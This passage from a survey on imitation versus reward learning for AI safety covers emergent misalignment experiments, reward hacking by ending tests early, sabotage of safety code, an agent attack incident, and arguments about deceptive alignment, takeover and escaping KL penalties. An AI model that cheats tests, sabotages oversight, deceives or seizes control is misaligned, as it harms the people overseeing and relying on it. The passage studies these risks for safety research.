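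Ren and colleagues kept training for eight passes. Scores in the other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and rose above the starting level. The model's answers grew much longer during the dip and became shorter as it recovered, which suggests that it copied the length of the reasoning before it learned to reason well. The table gives the final scores:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME'24 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
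|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 20,000 problems, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| 2,500 problems, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% |
| 20,000 problems, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| 20,000 problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| 20,000 rounds of an arithmetic game, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The second and third rows used the same number of updates and examples per update, so repeating fewer problems worked better than seeing more problems once each. The arithmetic game contains almost no knowledge of programming or science, so the model probably picked up habits such as checking a result and going back after a failed attempt, as Ren and colleagues also propose. The benefit depended on the model. One with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on the same mathematics data.

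Ren and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with GRPO, the outcome-reward method from the previous section, using the same problems and number of updates. Fine-tuning scored higher on all five reasoning tests, but the researchers do not claim it is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to how developers set it up.

### The source and amount of data

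The usual comparison also gives the two methods different amounts of data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning produced eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while the usual fine-tuning set held one correct answer to each. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one answer per problem did worse, whether the answers came from the larger model Qwen3-14B or from the reinforcement-trained model. Answers from the reinforcement-trained model gave better results than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mixture with 70% from the reinforcement-trained model did better still.

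Hou and colleagues then enlarged the fine-tuning set in stages. With about 39,600 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had found, the fine-tuned model came close to the one trained by reinforcement learning. When they added about 98,600 incorrect answers to match the total number of attempts, the two models performed about equally well. This improvement is surprising because 71% of the answers in the larger set were wrong. They suggest that many wrong answers still contain correct steps. They also found that larger sets include more of the rarer solution methods, and that models trained on these sets used those methods more often in other subjects.

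With Qwen3-8B-Base, the best fine-tuning mixture and reinforcement learning practically tied, averaging 42.6 and 42.5. Some of the scores behind the Qwen2.5-7B averages may reflect how models write their answers more than how they reason. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem scored 1.1%, well below chance.

The best mixtures for both models contained answers from the rewarded model, so fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning partly by copying its results. A developer using this recipe would have to run reinforcement learning first. The experiments show that a copied policy can transfer as well as a rewarded one, but not that developers can get such a policy without using a reward somewhere.

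### Harmful behaviour that spreads

A model can also carry bad behaviour from a narrow training task into unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers.

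Learning to write insecure code was not enough to make the model misaligned. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model learned to write the same code but did not give misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters. A model can fit the recorded answers by becoming malicious in general or only when it programs, and the demonstrations did not rule out the former.

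*Natural Emergent Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) found a similar spread when a model was trained with a reward. Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents or instructions describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success. When the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests of other kinds of misbehaviour. In one test, it worked on the code of a safety research project and tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

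After further training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Adding a line to the training prompt stating that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour mostly disappeared. As with the security class, training on the same actions led to much less misbehaviour in other situations when the context made those actions legitimate.

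Before fine-tuning a model on demonstrations, developers should check what the demonstrations imply about the assistant as well as what they teach it to do. When training uses a reward, the model produces the bad examples itself once it finds a loophole, so developers also have to monitor its attempts during training. Anthropic made the loopholes easy to find by describing them beforehand, so the 12% is not an estimate for ordinary training. The two experiments used different models and tests, so they don't establish which method spreads misbehaviour more.

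Checking demonstrations for harmful content may not be enough either. Ren and colleagues trained three models on mathematics data that contained nothing harmful, and all three then complied with more harmful requests. The increase was much smaller when the data had the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning. The share of responses to harmful requests that included a justification such as "for educational purposes" was 6.3% before training, 31.0% after training without the reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one. The models had not been through the safety training that usually precedes release, and that training might have reduced the effect.

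Outside such experiments, the effects of copying and reward are hard to separate because most developers use both on the same model. For example, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Because the agents were trained with both methods, nobody can attribute the behaviour to one of them.

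## 2016 to 2026: is an imitator safer when it does not know what to do?

Nobody can yet observe how a system far more capable than people would act in situations its training did not cover, so researchers have argued from general principles and proved theorems about idealised systems. Some argue that imitators would be safer, because an imitator has no score to push to extremes and, when unsure, should still do roughly what a person would do. The experiments on fine-tuned models give some reason to doubt this, because an imitator's behaviour outside the demonstrations depends on how it generalises.

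### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this view with respect to human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person on both counts, so this outcome becomes less likely as the imitation improves. By contrast, developers train reinforcement learning agents to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently competent agent with long-term plans could make extinction likely. They want regulators to restrict such planners without placing the same burden on imitators.

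The claim is narrow, since people lie, steal and start wars, and an accurate imitator could do the same. Most of the paper responds to six arguments that even an advanced imitator could cause extinction.

### A planner inside the imitator

Cohen and Hutter take one of these arguments from David Krueger (2019). People plan, and "achieve X" is often a simpler description of their actions than "achieve X the way a person would", which must also cover human habits and limits. A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore plan better than the people it copied. The surest way to achieve X might then be to take control of everyone who could interfere.

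Cohen and Hutter reply that no recorded human action is optimal in this sense, since nobody has taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A learner clever enough to seize control should also notice that the recorded actions are not optimal. A model that acts like a person in most contexts but like a perfect planner in a few is more complicated than one that acts like a person in all of them. If a small change to the model would make it predict people better, training would probably make that change.

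The reply is convincing where the recordings show human limits, but less so where they don't. Suppose no recorded task took longer than a month. A model that plans at most a month ahead and one that plans without limit could predict the same actions in those tasks, and the one without the limit may be simpler. Both would then have the same training loss, even though they would behave differently in a ten-year task.

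Another argument adapts the idea of deceptive alignment, from Hubinger and colleagues (2019). A goal-directed part of the network, or subagent, imitates people during training only to stop training from changing it, and pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter raise two objections:

- The subagent affects the training result only through its current prediction. It has no reason to believe that its world will continue after the next update, let alone that release will follow.
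- Some other part of the network must already compute what a person would do, and the subagent merely approves the result. A constant could do that job, so training would gradually put the subagent's parameters to better use.

They admit that the objection about parameters is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture. The objection about beliefs may be weaker for language models, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models. Those descriptions give the model the facts it would need, but it would also need a reason to act on them.

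Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out, because the imitator outputs only what the simulated person would do next. In a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe that it is becoming a superintelligence and acts like one. One answer is that human authors can't write a plan that would take over the world, so an accurate imitation of them couldn't either. Neither answer rules out harmful plans that people are able to write.

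In 2016, Paul Christiano made an argument about an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced its data. Some of these programs simulate whole worlds. Intelligent beings in one of those worlds might choose to output data like ours, so that the predictor trusts the program, and later insert a well-timed error that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings make the program needlessly complicated. The beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing, and a program that picks from the same range directly, without simulating the beings, explains the data equally well. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will build. The argument would also be hard to test, because ordinary neural networks don't search through all programs.

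### People with extraordinary power

The main argument also depends on how people use power. In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew pointed out that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history contains no evidence of what a person with that ability would do. He thought imitators were probably safe because they would lack that ability, rather than because they would have human motives.

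The person who posted the paper replied that people usually gain power gradually and have less reason to take risks for more once they are rich. They added that almost nobody would want extinction, since it would leave no one to admire them. Matthew agreed that people want extra wealth less as they get richer, but he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance.

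No demonstrator has had extraordinary power, so an imitator that had it would be in a state the demonstrations don't cover. Matthew's objection weakens the claim about seizing control more than the claim about extinction, because what people want for themselves and their families is some evidence of how they would treat everyone's survival.

Another commenter, Geoffrey, noted that some people want extinction or mass death, and that an imitator could copy them. The poster answered that such groups could not afford to train the most powerful models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. However, fine-tuning an existing model is much cheaper. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, which changed its behaviour in conversations unrelated to those examples.

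### Learning beyond the demonstrations

Pure imitation may also give up open-ended learning. People can spend months working out something nobody has understood before, and a record of what they did at each stage may not teach a model to continue the process. For example, a network could be trained on successive versions of a chess program as it improved by self-play from random moves to grandmaster strength. If the network learned how the program improves, it could go on to superhuman strength without any reward, but if it learned only how players of each strength move, it would stop improving at about grandmaster strength.

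A defender of imitation can reply that better methods might copy how people learn as well as what they do, but those methods don't exist yet. Developers could instead start with an imitator and train it further on a reward, but then the argument for imitation no longer applies to the resulting agent. An agent that had learned to race boats in CoastRunners by copying people might still end up circling in the lagoon after enough further training on the game's score.

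### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The arguments so far assume that the imitation is already good. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that limits what it does while it is still learning. They also dropped the assumption, used in the guarantees for cloning and DAgger, that the task restarts after each run. Restarts let a learner try again after a serious mistake and learn from it, but some tasks don't allow them. For example, a sales representative who offends a client can't restart the relationship.

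The imitator starts with a set of models of the expert, each with a prior weight. At each step it does the following:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the expert chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
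4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, let the expert choose the action.

Suppose the delivery robot is in B2 with a crate in front of it, and has two models of its expert, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. α is 0.1, so both models are plausible.

| Action | Model A (weight 0.6) | Model B (weight 0.4) | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
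| Turn back | 90% | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| Cross the wet concrete | 0% | 60% | 24% | 0% |
| Push the crate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ask the expert | – | – | – | 60% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator follows the weighted average, so it would cross the concrete 24% of the time, which the expert would never do if Model A is right. The pessimistic imitator never crosses on its own and asks the expert 60% of the time. If the expert turns back the first two times the robot asks, Model B's weight falls to about 7%, which is too low to count as plausible, and the robot then copies Model A without asking.

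Two answers are not much evidence. If Model B is right, the expert turns back twice in a row 9% of the time, and the robot then discards the correct model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If Model B is true, this lower bound is only 75%. Setting α to 0.0004 raises the bound to 99.9%, but the expert must then turn back seven times in a row before the robot stops asking.

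Their guarantee on the number of questions is

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| (24/w + 12) / α³,

where the sum runs over the imitator's whole life and |A| is the number of actions. A finite sum means that questions become rarer and rarer, although their total may still be infinite. The limit itself is enormous. With four actions, w = 0.4 and α = 0.0004, it is 4.5 trillion, so the robot could ask at every step for 4.5 trillion steps without exceeding it.

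A simulation suggests that the imitator asks for help far less often in practice. The expert was a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the agent decided at random whether the restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star, with probabilities that depended on the client. The imitator had about half a million models of these probabilities. A client left once the recommendations were clearly wrong for them. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly one recommendation in 25, and no client left. One of the models was exactly right, which made the task easier.

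The guarantee on rare events follows from taking the lowest probability. As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator is never more likely than the expert to take a given action by itself. Asking adds the expert's own choices, so an action with probability p under the expert has probability at most (1 + θ)p overall. If Model A is true, the expert pushes the crate 10% of the time. The robot asks 60% of the time, so the robot and its expert together push it 10% + 60% × 10% = 16% of the time.

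These factors multiply over a run. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used the decline in θ to prove that if the expert's probability p of causing an event within a fixed number of steps falls to zero, the upper bound on the imitator's probability does too. The bound falls very slowly, roughly as 1/(log 1/p)³. An event that the expert would never cause can't happen while the true model stays plausible, but the guarantee gives little protection against events that are merely unlikely, such as a one-in-a-million accident. Since θ is at most 1, 100 steps could multiply an event's probability by up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the published formula gives no tighter bound over so short a run.

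### Keeping a reward-driven agent close to an imitator

Language model developers often start reinforcement learning from an imitator and penalise the agent for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the KL divergence KL(agent ‖ imitator), the same measure used in on-policy distillation, with the imitator in the teacher's place. If the imitator were a perfect copy of a trusted person, the penalty would be infinite for anything the person would never do, which would rule it out.

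Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show why an imperfect copy can undermine this. Suppose a trusted person never presses a certain button, while the imitator gives it a 1% chance. The imitation is good, since KL(person ‖ imitator) is only 0.01. But an agent that matches the imitator, pressing the button 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the person.

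In a new situation, a cautious imitator can't rule out much. The main theorem turns this into a limit on how well the penalty can work. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as a crate appearing in the corridor. The proof then has these steps:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers as a model of the person.
2. Construct a twin that behaves identically until E happens and afterwards earns nearly the highest possible reward.
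3. Until E happens, the program and its twin make the same predictions, so no recording can favour one over the other.
4. The imitator's prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. If describing the event, the reward and the target score takes Δ extra bits, the twins together hold a share of the weight of about 2^(−Δ).
5. Once E happens, the agent can behave as the twins do. The imitator gives any such course of action at least about 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the agent gives it, so the total divergence is at most about Δ bits.

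With Δ = 30, the agent uses about 30 bits in total, whether it then acts for ten steps or ten million. More demonstrations make some events familiar, but they barely help. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem is consistent with the claim that imitation alone is probably safe. When Δ is 30, an imitator sampled directly would behave like the twins only about once in a billion runs. An agent optimising a reward searches for such behaviour and makes it common. Whether this is harmful depends on the reward, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues assume that getting nearly maximal reward requires doing something bad, such as taking control of the reward signal.

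Other measures of distance can be worse. If developers limit the total variation distance from the imitator, which is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, only reward-maximising actions become more likely than under the imitator, even if the imitator copies the person perfectly.

The theorem applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also tested a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward for each student reply based on how positive the reply sounded. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's part and also served as the imitator. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

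With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 points, so the agent could collect many small rewards in one conversation. It used much of its budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost no divergence, as in the proof. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of silent turns, so a low average divergence per token gives little protection.

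Ten nats correspond to behaviour that the imitator might produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations stay silent even that often, so the agent probably differed more from people than from the model that imitated them. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, rated the base model's transcripts above those of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that a reward can lead an imitator to simple, unlikely behaviour but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't test whether the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple.

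They propose using the pessimistic imitator for the penalty. Its probabilities are never higher than the trusted person's while the true model is plausible, so

KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ person).

Any agent that stays within its budget when measured against the pessimistic imitator therefore also stays within it when measured against the person. In the robot example, crossing the concrete would carry an infinite penalty as long as Model A was plausible. Sometimes no action fits the budget, and the agent has to ask for help. Staying close to people also limits how far the agent can surpass them.

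### Pessimism about the world

A reward-driven agent can instead be cautious about what its actions will cause. The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, has a weighted set of models of the world and can let a mentor act in its place. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the most probable world models until their combined weight exceeds β, for example 95%.
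2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and compute what the mentor would earn.
4. Let the mentor act if that exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking falls to zero. The safety guarantee concerns any event E that is simple enough for one of the agent's world models to detect. With probability at least

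1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes E before the mentor has done so. Here w is the prior weight of the true world model, and c compares it with the weight of a twin. If c·w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the probability is at least 99%. The designers don't have to know what E is.

The twin is a world model that matches the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. No experience can rule it out before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids E or leaves the choice to the mentor. The proof against the KL penalty applies the same construction to models of the person, where the twins that nobody can rule out allow the agent to act instead of restraining it.

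The agent is not an imitator. Suppose a mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns ½. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent, however pessimistic it is, eventually chooses heads more than half the time. It can therefore outperform its mentor, but an observer could eventually tell the two apart from their choices.

Their performance results hold only in the limit. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related agent that returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes optimisation risky. The agent's total loss relative to the best of several mentors grows more slowly than the number of steps, and its own policy does not trigger a given simple event until a mentor has.

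### Asking before an irreversible mistake

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever, but the agent does not know which is which. It may never recover if it tries both and may miss the high reward if it tries neither, so it needs some outside information.

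They measure regret, the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state. Some other definitions compare the two only in states the agent reached. Under those, a car stuck in a ditch adds no further regret, because the mentor could not get it out either. Their definition includes the reward lost at every step in the ditch.

The agent works as follows:

1. A learning program proposes an action, based on the mentor's earlier answers.
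2. The agent finds the most similar stored state in which the mentor chose that action.
3. If even that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks occasionally at random, so that the learning program keeps improving.

The method relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor's action in one state is used in another, the chance of lasting harm rises by at most L times the distance between the states, for some constant L. A mistake in a familiar state therefore adds at most Lε to that chance. For a task of T steps, a suitable choice of ε makes the total added chance shrink as T grows. With n numbers describing each state, both the regret and the number of questions are then of order

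T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. This grows more slowly than T, so the agent gradually stops needing the mentor. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. In a finite environment, an agent could eventually ask about every state.

The share of steps with a question falls very slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when n is 1, 100,000 when n is 2 and 530,000 when n is 10. With n = 10, the share would not fall to 1% until about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recordings at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

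Their agent never observes a reward, although they use one to judge it. It is in effect an interactive imitator like DAgger's learner, but its guarantee covers irreversible harm and it asks for help before it acts, much as SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger hand control back to the expert.

### Testing the assumptions

The pessimistic imitator asks only when its plausible models disagree. Suppose the robot's expert would wait for someone to move the crate. Both models in the example would then be wrong, but because both give a 10% chance of pushing, the robot would push the crate one time in ten without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that a computer model of a person will never be exact, and hope that a close approximation would be enough. Rohatgi and colleagues' results for ordinary cloning suggest caution, because a small mismatch in that setting could grow with the length of the task.

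Measuring the distance between states avoids the need for disagreement, but the measure has to reflect danger. Plaut and colleagues mention spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a measure based only on size would treat the two as similar, and the agent might not ask for help. The algorithm also assumes the agent can measure these distances perfectly, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem.

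All these methods need an expert who can answer well and in time. In an unfamiliar situation, the expert may not know what to do either. The guarantee for Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, even by accident. A mentor who supervises from outside may also miss danger in a plan that is too complicated to follow. Letting the mentor choose the action avoids that problem, because the mentor would be unlikely to carry out such a plan unaided. The imitator's rare-event guarantee also assumes that the environment responds identically to the imitator and the expert, which fails if clients leave when they discover that a program is writing to them.

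None of the ideal agents is ready for use. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator is computable if its models are restricted to fast programs, but it would still need far too much computation. An ensemble of networks is a natural substitute for the set of plausible models, but networks trained by the same method may all make the same mistake. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

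If no expert is available, an agent might do nothing in unfamiliar situations. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can abstain, and that acts to learn only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The agent's total loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions if the inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. Abstaining suits a program that reads X-rays, which can leave a difficult one unread, but not a self-driving car on a motorway, where stopping in its lane may be the most dangerous thing it could do.
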